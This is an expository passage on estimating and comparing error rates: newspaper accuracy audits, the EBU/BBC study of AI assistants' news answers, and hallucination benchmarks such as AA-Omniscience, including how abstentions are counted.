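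A second method estimates the total number of errors by comparing two incomplete lists, as ecologists do to count animals and epidemiologists to count patients. If one checker finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. This works only if being on one list doesn't change an error's chance of being on the other. We can test the method on Maier's figures, because sources had identified 1,220 flawed stories. Sources complained about 130 stories, papers corrected 23, and 4 were on both lists, so the formula gives 130 × 23 / 4, or about 750. An overlap of four is too small to rely on, but we would expect an underestimate if the same conspicuous errors attract both complaints and corrections. Comparing human and AI reviewers might instead produce an overestimate, because *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that they flag largely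 different paragraphs, and a small overlap makes the estimated total too large.

Auditing a random sample avoids most of these assumptions, and it is essentially what Maier did when he compared corrections with a survey. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in a month and users report 2,000 errors. The company checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers and finds 50 wrong, which implies about 50,000 wrong answers overall. If all the reports are valid and concern different answers, users reported about 4 percent of the errors. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 3 to 5 percent. Users would have reported only about two of the 50 wrong answers in the sample, so dividing the monthly totals gives a far more precise figure than counting reports within the sample.

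The auditors will miss some errors too, and planting known errors among the 1,000 answers would show how many. If they caught 80 percent of the planted errors, the 50 real errors they found would imply a total of 62 or 63 in the sample. The share of errors that users reported would then fall from 4 percent to 3.2 percent.

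## Judging a published audit: the BBC and EBU study of AI assistants

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated AI assistants' answers about the news in a study published in October 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated the study, and the BBC led it, following up its own smaller study from that February. The EBU's full report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes the method in detail and gives the counts behind most of its percentages, so readers can check it as they would a newspaper audit.

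### Thirty questions, asked 23 times

The researchers started with the news questions that BBC audiences searched for most, added some from EBU data, and kept the 30 that the largest number of broadcasters had covered. These included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put all 30 to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat each time. Most used their own language, and Finland's Yle used both Finnish and Swedish. That makes 23 sets of 120 questions (30 for each of the four assistants), or 2,760 in total. Some broadcasters also asked their own questions, which are not included in the main results.

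Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from reading their websites, but lifted those blocks while collecting the answers.

Journalists then rated 2,709 of the answers. The rest were missing because an assistant had refused, something had gone wrong in collecting the answer, or a reviewer was unavailable. In all, 271 journalists took part, and each rated about 11 answers, including those to the extra questions. They used five criteria:

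- Accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations.
- Sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources supported the claims.
- Whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact.
- Editorialisation, meaning opinions that the assistant had added and that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
- Context, meaning whether a non-expert would learn enough to understand the answer.

On each criterion, the journalist chose among no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An accuracy issue was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", and minor mistakes counted as "some issues".

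### From 81 percent to 20

The ratings give very different error rates depending on which issues count. At least one issue appeared in 81 percent of answers, and at least one significant issue appeared in 45 percent, the figure most coverage led with. Significant sourcing issues affected 31 percent of answers, and significant accuracy issues, including misquotation, affected 20 percent.

The figures for separate criteria add up to more than 45 percent because many answers failed on more than one criterion. Answers with a significant issue failed on an average of about 1.7 of the five criteria. For example, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact, linked to an unrelated newspaper video, altered a quotation and gave almost no context.

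The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. All columns except the first were calculated from the report's appendix. The quotation column covers only answers that contained a direct quotation.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | General accuracy | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
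| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Gemini was easily the worst assistant overall, but it had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracy on the general accuracy question, at 14 percent (94 of 675 answers). ChatGPT's rate was 6 points higher, at 20 percent (135 of 678), with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference if we treat the answers as independent. Gemini's lead over Perplexity could easily be chance. Gemini also loses its advantage under two other reasonable definitions of inaccuracy. When misquotations are included, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of answers. When minor inaccuracies are included instead, Gemini's rate was 50 percent, worse than Copilot's (45) and Perplexity's (46) and slightly better than ChatGPT's (51).

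Nearly all of the Gemini answers counted in its 76 percent had a significant sourcing issue. Only about 4 percent of its answers had significant issues on other criteria but not on sourcing. Gemini also accounted for 57 percent of the significant sourcing issues in the study. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been 34 percent instead of 45.

The researchers also counted an answer as having a significant sourcing issue if it had no direct link to a source. A missing link is a real fault in a news answer because the reader can't check it, but it isn't a false statement. About 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no direct link. One of them, given to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, included the claim that Türkiye's status with the European Union was too widely known to need a link. That answer belongs in the 45 percent even if all its claims about Türkiye were true.

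The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), nevertheless said that assistants misrepresent the news "45% of the time". A Journalism.co.uk headline changed this to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The BBC's earlier study had found significant issues in 51 percent of answers, and Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) similarly reported that 51 percent "contained errors". The appropriate figure for serious factual error is the 17 or 20 percent, depending on whether a misquotation counts.

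### What the researchers did well

The researchers chose ordinary questions without regard to difficulty. If anything, the selection favoured the assistants. Because the researchers had to settle the list well in advance, it left out most breaking stories, which assistants find especially hard. They also picked subjects that the broadcasters had covered and gave the assistants access to the coverage.

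Every answer carried the date it was produced, and journalists judged it by the facts on that date. Without the dates, a journalist could have penalised an assistant for missing something that happened after it answered. The date matters for a question like "Who is the Pope?" Francis had died in April, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death.

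The study also assessed whether an answer was true separately from whether its sources supported it. The companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), describes a Copilot answer to Canada's CBC that gave NATO's membership as 30. The answer accurately reflected its source, a 2023 CBC story, so it would have passed a test that only compared the two. But Sweden had joined since then, and NATO had 32 members.

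Very little data was missing. The overall rate would be 44 percent if none of the 51 missing answers had a significant issue, and 46 percent if all of them did. The newspaper surveys, which depended on replies from busy strangers, were missing a much larger share of their data.

The researchers also hid the assistants' names from the journalists, though this probably worked less well than intended. Broadcasters noticed that Copilot tended to give short answers and Perplexity long lists of sources, so a journalist who knew the products could have guessed which one wrote an answer. One Copilot answer also cited a Bing results page, a possible clue because Microsoft owns both products.

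The toolkit sorts the problems into 38 types, 14 of which concern sourcing. For example, it separates invented facts from outdated ones, and altered quotations from fabricated ones. It would have been even more useful with a count for each type. We can't tell from either document what share of the inaccurate answers were merely out of date, though the researchers call outdated information one of the most common problems.

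### An instruction that few users would type

The researchers told assistants to use a broadcaster's material because they wanted to see how the assistants would treat it. They didn't penalise an assistant for using other sources, but the instruction may have created some of the problems they found.

Gemini made a wrong or unverifiable sourcing claim in 54 percent of its answers. Typically it wrote something like "according to RTVE and other sources" and then linked to a different organisation or to nothing. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 percent of its answers. The researchers suspect that Gemini responded to the instruction by mentioning the broadcaster without using its reporting.

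Someone who asks for NPR's reporting and gets an answer falsely credited to NPR has a fair complaint, so these were real failures. But we don't know how often they would happen to someone who simply asked the question. The researchers could have found out by leaving the request for a particular broadcaster's reporting out of half the questions. Because they didn't, Gemini's 72 percent for sourcing is a poor estimate of its performance in ordinary use. The 45 percent for all four assistants has the same problem to a lesser extent.

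### Judges with a stake in the result

The broadcasters who rated the answers compete with AI assistants for audiences. In the report, they ask AI companies for more control over how assistants use their content and suggest that regulators look at how easily people can find public broadcasters' material. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 teams, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Between the first study and the second, Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, said AI companies were "playing with fire", according to Press Gazette.

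Newspaper sources also had a stake in the stories they checked, and it affected their complaints about judgement more than their complaints about facts. Some of the broadcasters' complaints depend on judgement too. NOS objected that ChatGPT had called some climate measures "positive" when other people might consider them inadequate or harmful. Spain's RTVE objected that ChatGPT had said a French politician lacked "experience" when the source had suggested a lack of "preparation".

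The ratings don't suggest that the broadcasters were looking for excuses to mark answers down. If they had been, we would expect high rates of significant problems on the criteria that leave the most room for opinion, but those rates were the lowest in the study. Six percent of answers had significant problems with separating opinion from fact, and 6 percent of those that used the broadcaster's content had significant editorialisation. Many of the sourcing problems were easy to verify, since anyone can see whether an answer contains a link. The broadcasters' interests may have influenced which faults they counted as significant more than how they rated individual answers.

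### How much the journalists agreed

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. If 23 sets of about 118 answers all had the same true rate, their measured rates would typically span about 18 points by chance, so the 41-point range must have other causes. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some broadcasters' websites may be harder for them to use. The researchers acknowledge that differences in how teams applied the ratings probably also contributed.

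Language can't explain every difference. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports significant issues in 53 percent of the answers to DW's questions, compared with 37 percent for the BBC. Both worked in English and used the same 30 core questions, although the BBC figure also covers extra ones. The rates of significant accuracy issues were much closer, at 29 percent for DW and 25 percent for the BBC.

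At least two people have to rate the same answers to separate differences between answers from differences between journalists. The researchers don't describe doing this, and they give no measure of agreement. They gave the journalists written guidance, videos and examples of each rating, which should have made the ratings more consistent. But the results still depended heavily on where each journalist drew the line between "some" and "significant" issues. On the general accuracy question, 840 answers had some issues and 464 had significant ones. If stricter journalists had rated a quarter of the 840 as having significant issues, the rate of significant inaccuracy would have risen from 17 to 25 percent.

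*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a later test of AI answers about politics and current events, includes the missing step. At least two specialists independently labelled each item in the final test sets, and a more senior expert settled disagreements. They marked a factual claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited and 0.69 for whether the source was state-controlled media. On an earlier set, rewriting the guidelines had raised agreement about source types from 0.74 to 0.82. Deciding whether a mistake would materially mislead a reader is probably harder than deciding whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank, so we can't assume that the broadcasters' journalists would have agreed as often.

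Teams at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue their journalists had recorded, to see whether the evidence was clear and the classification right. They also checked the sourcing records, and the central team then rechecked the data. This should have removed many wrongly flagged issues. The researchers describe no equivalent review of answers that journalists had passed or rated as having only "some issues", so the 81 percent figure was checked less thoroughly than the 45 percent figure.

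Journalists may well have missed problems, because some reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. If 5 percent of the answers without a recorded significant issue actually had one, the true rate would be about 48 percent, higher than the published figure. But the broadcasters had a stake in the result, and if they judged answers too harshly, that would have inflated the figure. Nobody can tell which effect is larger, or correct the rate for the journalists' mistakes, without rechecking a random sample of all the answers.

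Rating 300 answers a second time would have added about 11 percent to the work. ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF all work in German, so they could have rated some of one another's answers.

The number of answers also makes the study look more precise than it is. If the 2,709 answers were independent, the margin of error on the 45 percent figure would be just under 2 points. The spread between broadcasters suggests a margin of about 4 points, and the small number of questions adds further uncertainty. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different overall percentage.

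### The BBC's change from 51 to 37 percent

The BBC had rated answers from the same four assistants in its first study. According to Advanced Television's *Study: Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants* (2025), 51 percent had significant issues. Nineteen percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13 percent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from those articles. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy "but perhaps not as high as we found".

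In the second study, 37 percent of the answers the BBC rated had significant issues. Only this figure can be compared with the 51 percent from the first study, because the 45 percent includes ratings by 21 other broadcasters. Comparing 51 with 45 would mix the change over time with the change in who asked the questions and rated the answers.

The drop of 14 points is based on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. The fall in significant accuracy issues, from 31 to 25 percent, is within the margin of error of about 7 points. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with its rate of significant issues falling from 46 to 25 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. ChatGPT's result is unsurprising because the researchers list its model as GPT-4o in both rounds.

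Some changes between the rounds may have hidden improvement, and others may have exaggerated it. In December 2024 the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, but in 2025 it used free ones, which may be worse. The second set of questions had fewer developing stories, so it was probably easier. The researchers also changed some definitions slightly. They present the comparison as a general sense of direction, and it can't support much more than that. A firmer comparison would need the same questions in both rounds, with answers that don't change over time.

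### Replies, criticism and newer models

The companies said little about the method. Reuters asked them for comment, but its story, carried by Deccan Herald, gives only earlier statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on hallucinations, and Google had said it welcomed feedback. Perplexity claimed on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes had 93.9 percent factual accuracy. The journalists had tested Perplexity's free default search, so that figure can't be compared with their results.

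The most sustained criticism came from *"AI lies!"* (2025), an opinion piece on Startbase, a German website about start-ups. It complains that German media repeated the results without examining the design, and quotes the chairman of ARD, which took part in the study, as saying that the study supported ARD's line. It also argues that the researchers tested free versions, which don't always search the web, and then blamed them for outdated answers. It attributes many of the failures to users who don't understand the tools, because a model without search has no information about events after its training and can't identify where it learned a fact.

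The complaint about the coverage is fair. The argument about free versions is weaker, because the researchers wanted to measure what most people get, and they chose assistants that could search. Users can't be expected to know whether an assistant searched before it named the wrong pope. The argument about sources is stronger for simple, settled facts, where an answer can be useful without a link, than for claims about recent news. It doesn't excuse an assistant that credits a broadcaster with something the broadcaster never reported.

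The models the journalists tested have since been replaced. By October 16, 2025, days before the study came out, ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. By February 2026, when *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* ran its test, Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3. The 45 percent therefore describes the free assistants of spring 2025 and is not a current error rate.

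When the EBU published the study, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The researchers acknowledged that their method took too much of journalists' time to serve as a regular benchmark. No new round seems to have taken place by the following summer. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), about an EBU event in Geneva that July, still gives the 45 percent figure, which by then was based on answers more than a year old.

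## Comparing error rates across models, years and human writers

A newer error rate for AI assistants can be fairly compared with the EBU's 45 percent only if both studies asked similar questions, counted the same faults and used equally strict checkers. People compared the results of newspaper audits even though the audits rarely met those conditions.

### Did American newspapers become less accurate?

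In 2006 the European Journalism Observatory compared Charnley's 46 percent with Maier's 61 percent and concluded that American journalists had become more prone to error. The 15-point rise is too large to be sampling error (the margin is about 4 points), but the list of errors, the newspapers and the response rate all changed between the two audits.

The list of errors each study counted probably matters most. Maier found objective errors in 48 percent of stories, just 2 points above Charnley's 46 percent. But Charnley's sources also reported errors of meaning, some of which later researchers would have called subjective, so the comparable figure for Maier is probably somewhere between 48 percent and 61 percent, his figure for all errors. If Charnley's questionnaire would have picked up half of Maier's stories that had only subjective errors, the comparable figure would be 54 or 55 percent,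 a rise of 8 or 9 points.

The choice of newspapers could also have affected the rate, since the best and worst papers in Maier's survey were 15 points apart on objective errors. But some of that gap was chance, and Charnley averaged three papers, so his choice probably can't explain the whole rise. Stories may also have become longer, and an increase in length of about 50 percent could by itself have raised the rate from 46 to 61 percent.

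Sources returned 59 percent of Charnley's questionnaires and 68 percent of Maier's. The rate for all the stories could be from 27 to 68 percent in 1936 and from 42 to 73 percent in Maier's survey, depending on what the other sources would have said. These ranges overlap a good deal, but non-response explains the rise only if the people who didn't reply were unusually critical in 1936 or unusually satisfied later. If non-respondents in both surveys would have claimed errors half as often as respondents, the rates would fall to 37 and 51 percent and the gap would hardly change.

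Sources may also have become stricter. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 2009 Pew Research Center survey in which 63 percent of Americans said news stories were often inaccurate, the public's worst assessment up to then. People who expect mistakes probably look harder for them. The trend would be unaffected if sources had always exaggerated errors to the same degree, but nobody has shown that they did.

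American newspapers may have become somewhat less accurate between 1936 and 2005, but the eight audits from that period don't establish a steady decline. A straight line fitted to the audits, counting each equally, shows the error rate rising by 1.8 percentage points a decade, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 4.5.

### Why Swiss sources claimed more errors

Comparing countries in the same decade, with nearly the same questionnaire, removes some of these problems. Porlezza and colleagues found factual errors in 60 percent of stories in Switzerland, a higher rate than in Italy or the United States, where it was 48 percent. They had predicted more errors in Switzerland and Italy than in the United States, but expected the most in Italy, where they considered journalism less professionalised.

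Swiss sources nevertheless seemed happier with their newspapers. They rated the errors as milder than American sources did (2.5 against 2.8 out of 7) and the papers as more credible. More than half said they would be "eager" to help the paper again, compared with slightly more than a third of Americans. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that the Swiss may have reported small mistakes because they expected more of newspapers.

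We can roughly test that explanation with the severity ratings. Adding up the categories gives 1.14 factual errors per Swiss story and 0.81 per American story. Suppose Swiss sources reported the same 0.81 errors as the Americans, with the same average severity, plus another 0.33 that Americans would have ignored. To produce the lower Swiss average, those extra errors would need an average rating of about 1.9, close to what sources gave a misspelling. A less demanding person might not bother to report an error that minor.

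This explanation doesn't account for wrong names. Swiss sources reported them more than twice as often as American sources did and rated them as more serious. If the extra Swiss reports had been trivial, the average Swiss rating should have been lower. Either Swiss papers got more names wrong, or Swiss sources minded more when it happened.

A comparison among the Swiss papers supports the idea that expectations mattered. The papers with fewer factual errors also tended to have milder ones. If that pattern held across countries, and Swiss papers were simply less accurate than American ones, we would expect the Swiss errors to be more severe as well as more numerous. This evidence is weak because it comes from five papers whose error rates ranged only from 57 to 63 percent.

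Experts also made up a larger share of the Swiss sources (24.5 percent) than of the American ones (11.6 percent), and an expert may object to a simplification that a city official would accept. Porlezza and colleagues offer another explanation, under which the difference in accuracy would be real. European reporters tended to review one another's work, while at least two full-time editors traditionally checked an American story before publication.

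Researchers could have sent both groups of sources a few identical stories with known errors, to tell whether a higher error rate reflected stricter sources or less accurate papers. If Swiss sources reported 80 percent of those errors and American sources 60 percent, much of the gap in measured error rates would come from the sources.

### Half of news stories and 45 percent of AI answers

Sources find errors in about half of newspaper stories, and journalists found significant issues in 45 percent of AI answers, but these figures don't show that AI assistants are more accurate, because they count very different things. Newspaper sources could report any error, including a misspelling, while the 45 percent excludes minor issues, which would raise the AI figure to 81 percent. But a lack of direct links counted as a significant issue in an AI answer, and every printed newspaper story would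 fail that test.

Reporters and AI assistants also do different jobs. A reporter finds out what happened at a council meeting, and auditors ask someone who was there whether the story is right. An assistant mostly repeats what reporters have already published, so it starts with their errors and may add its own. But it can also compare several reports and drop a mistake that only one of them made.

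Another common mistake is to compare figures with different units. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. That rate is much lower than 45 percent, but it is a share of claims, whereas the 45 percent is a share of answers.

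### A fair test against human writers

For a fair comparison, people and an AI model should answer the same questions, and the same checkers should mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Suppose researchers choose 400 questions readers have sent to newspapers. A journalist and the model each write about 200 words in answer to each question, both with access to the web. An editor removes differences in layout, and the checkers receive the answers in random order. The journalist should have as much time as a newsroom normally allows, and the researchers should report how long that was, because a journalist with ten minutes and one with a day are different baselines.

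The checkers may still recognise an AI model's style, as several of the headache specialists thought they could. Researchers can test for this by asking checkers to guess who wrote each answer after marking it. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are right 90 percent of the time, the checkers effectively knew who wrote each answer, and the result could partly reflect their opinion of AI.

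Researchers can then compare the answers question by question, as they would for two models. Suppose only the journalists are wrong on 40 of the 400 questions, and only the assistant is wrong on 20. The assistant's error rate is 5 points lower, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. With 200 questions and the same proportions, the margin would be 5.3 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

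Researchers could also adapt the newspaper audit by giving a reporter's notes and documents to another reporter and to an AI model, having each write the story, and sending the person named in it one of the two versions at random. Random assignment would spread strict sources evenly between human and AI stories, so a difference in claimed errors would be due to the stories or to chance. The sources would also know things that no document contains. However, this design tests writing from notes and wouldn't show whether an AI model can gather the facts.

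Published comparisons meet some of these conditions. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, on a test it reported in August 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the same 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did.

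Search results are a useful baseline for chatbots, since many people would otherwise have used a search engine, but NPR had to define failure differently for each product. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. The chatbots did better even though this rule is generous to search engines, because a reader might never click on the good link.

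The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, though they are harder to compare. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. If Bing's summaries tended to appear on harder questions, its failure rate would look worse than Google's even if the two were equally good. Comparing them only on questions where both gave a summary would remove that difference but leave at most 14 questions.

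Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a reasonable objection to quoting the results as an everyday error rate. It matters less when comparing products, because they all got the same questions.

Researchers can also spoil a baseline by using it to choose their test material. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. This ensured that the task was possible, but it also guaranteed Google a score of 100 percent on finding the article. The test could therefore show that the AI tools failed on excerpts where Google succeeded, but not how often Google fails.

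In November 2026, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. An employer may care more about whether a model meets that standard than about its error rate. But the test doesn't show how often employees meet the standard themselves, and someone would have to mark their work in the same way to find out.

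### When a refusal counts as a failure

Reporters who aren't sure of a fact can leave it out, although sources may then complain that something is missing, and a chatbot can say it doesn't know. Researchers who compare error rates have to decide how to count these abstentions, and changing the counting rule can reverse a trend.

In 2024 NewsGuard tested chatbots from ten companies on false stories spread by Russia. Of 570 answers, 181 repeated the story, including 29 that added a disclaimer. Another 245 debunked it, and 144 were refusals. NewsGuard counted the refusals as containing no misinformation and reported a misinformation rate of 31.75 percent. In its report for June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) counted refusals as failures. Of 330 answers from 11 chatbots, 94 contained false information and 38 were non-responses, for a fail rate of 40 percent.

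| How refusals count | 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 32% | 28% |
| As failures | 57% | 40% |
| Left out of the total | 42% | 32% |

Chatbots scored better in the later audit under any one of the three rules. They appear to get worse in the published figures, 32 and 40 percent, only because of the way NewsGuard counted refusals. The false stories had also changed, so we can't be sure that the chatbots improved.

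Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots no longer refused any prompts in NewsGuard's study that September. NewsGuard said that "eschewing caution has had a real cost", because the chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news.

### How often models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a test that measures abstention directly. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, under instructions that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Another AI model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

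If c, p, i and a are the numbers in those four groups, the main figures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. It leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

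Suppose model A answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and half of the rest incorrectly. Model B answers 50 percent correctly and 15 percent of the rest incorrectly. Both abstain on the remaining questions.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 7.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 11.1% | 13.0% |
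| Abstentions | 10% | 42.5% |
| Net score | 70 | 42.5 |

B's hallucination rate is less than a third of A's, but B answers only a slightly smaller share of questions wrongly. Among the answers each model gave, a larger share of B's are wrong. A user who can look up the missing answers might prefer B, and one who needs an answer now would probably choose A.

Researchers also use "hallucination rate" for different fractions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each answered 38.8 percent of questions accurately. As shares of all questions, it reports hallucination rates of 30 percent for Llama, which often abstained, and 58.67 percent for Gemma, which almost never did. The AA-Omniscience method would give rates of 49 and 96 percent.

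The net score combines knowledge and guessing by subtracting a point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If the penalty were three points, it should answer only when more than 75 percent sure. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in November 2025. A low hallucination rate can be just as uninformative. In a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

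### Results from late 2026

The table shows how some leading models did on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, so rows from the two versions shouldn't be compared directly. The wrong-answer figures and a few others come from applying the formulas to published results, so they may be off by a point or more, and Fable's hallucination rate may be off by several points.

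| Model | Version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
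| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |

The first two rows are from November 2025 and the others from September 2026 onwards. GPT-5 answered about half of the questions wrongly and GPT-6 Astra about a fifth. Astra improved because it answered more questions correctly and, when it didn't have the correct answer, more often declined to answer instead of guessing.

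Gemini 4 Argon closely matches model B from the example. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but it made far fewer wrong guesses, so the two had nearly the same net score. The lower rate of wrong guesses was a large change for Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent a year earlier, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*.

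The hallucination rate is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong, as Anthropic's Claude models show. Fable 5.2 seems to have guessed on a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer than Opus 5.5 did, but it gave fewer wrong answers overall because there were fewer questions it couldn't answer. With a two-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable would still score higher than both Gemini models, but with a four-point penalty it would score lower than both.

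In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest published rate among these late-2026 models. It also ranked the model second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was therefore between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which means it answered between 12 and 20 percent of the questions wrongly. That isn't its error rate in everyday use, because the researchers chose difficult questions and didn't let models search.

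Argon's two rows show how misleading a comparison across versions can be. Its hallucination rate was 15 percent in September and 4 percent in October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 11 percent for Carbon, Google's newer model. On the same questions, Carbon guessed nearly three times as often as Argon, whose rate was 4 percent. Comparing Carbon's rate with Argon's September figure would wrongly suggest that Carbon guessed less.

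Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. That can't easily account for the fall in Argon's hallucination rate from 15 to 4 percent, because removing easy questions takes out mostly correct answers, which don't enter that rate. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51 to 50 percent. Something else about the test or about Argon probably changed too.

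A model's settings also affect its hallucination rate. Carbon's was 11 percent with high reasoning effort and 4 percent with medium effort. Two settings of one model can therefore produce rates that differ as much as those of two models, so a published comparison should state which settings it used.

### Asking the same question again

Two models can have the same error rate but differ in how predictable their errors are. Suppose both get 90 percent of answers right on a single try. One always fails the same 10 percent of questions, while the other has a 90 percent chance of getting any question right each time. If we ask each question ten times, the first model will answer 90 percent of the questions correctly all ten times, and the second only about 35 percent.

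The second model's errors are easier to catch, even though it sounds worse. A user who asked it three times and took the majority answer would be right 97 percent of the time. Asking the first model again wouldn't help, because it would repeat the same wrong answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, asks the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He recommends this to NPR's readers and says the second response is usually better.

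An average score can be stable even if individual answers change from run to run. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the net score, which they take as a reason to run the full test only once. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, because changing a single answer from right to wrong moves the score by 0.033 on the published scale of −100 to 100. On the published scale, then, the standard deviation was less than half a point.

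Individual answers could still have varied a good deal between runs. If the model had an even chance of getting each of 900 of the 6,000 questions right, and always answered the others the same way, the standard deviation of the share it got right would be 0.0025. A single run is therefore enough to rank models, but not to tell a user whether a particular answer would be the same tomorrow. To measure that consistency, researchers should report the share of questions a model gets right on every try as well as the average.

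### Reusing questions a year later

When researchers reuse questions to compare this year's models with last year's, the newer models may have been trained on the answers. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots may do much better on a false story once they have been trained on articles debunking it. A model that debunks the monastery story in 2027, for example, may do so only because it was trained on NPR's article about it.

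Companies can also fix failures on the specific questions a study has published. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which Bing's summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing a summary. Repeating them would show fewer failures, even if Bing handled new false stories no better than before.

Keeping some questions private reduces the risk that models have learned the answers. Artificial Analysis published some of the AA-Omniscience questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had learned the published answers. One or two models could have learned them without changing the average much, which is a reason to compare each model's scores on the two sets as well.

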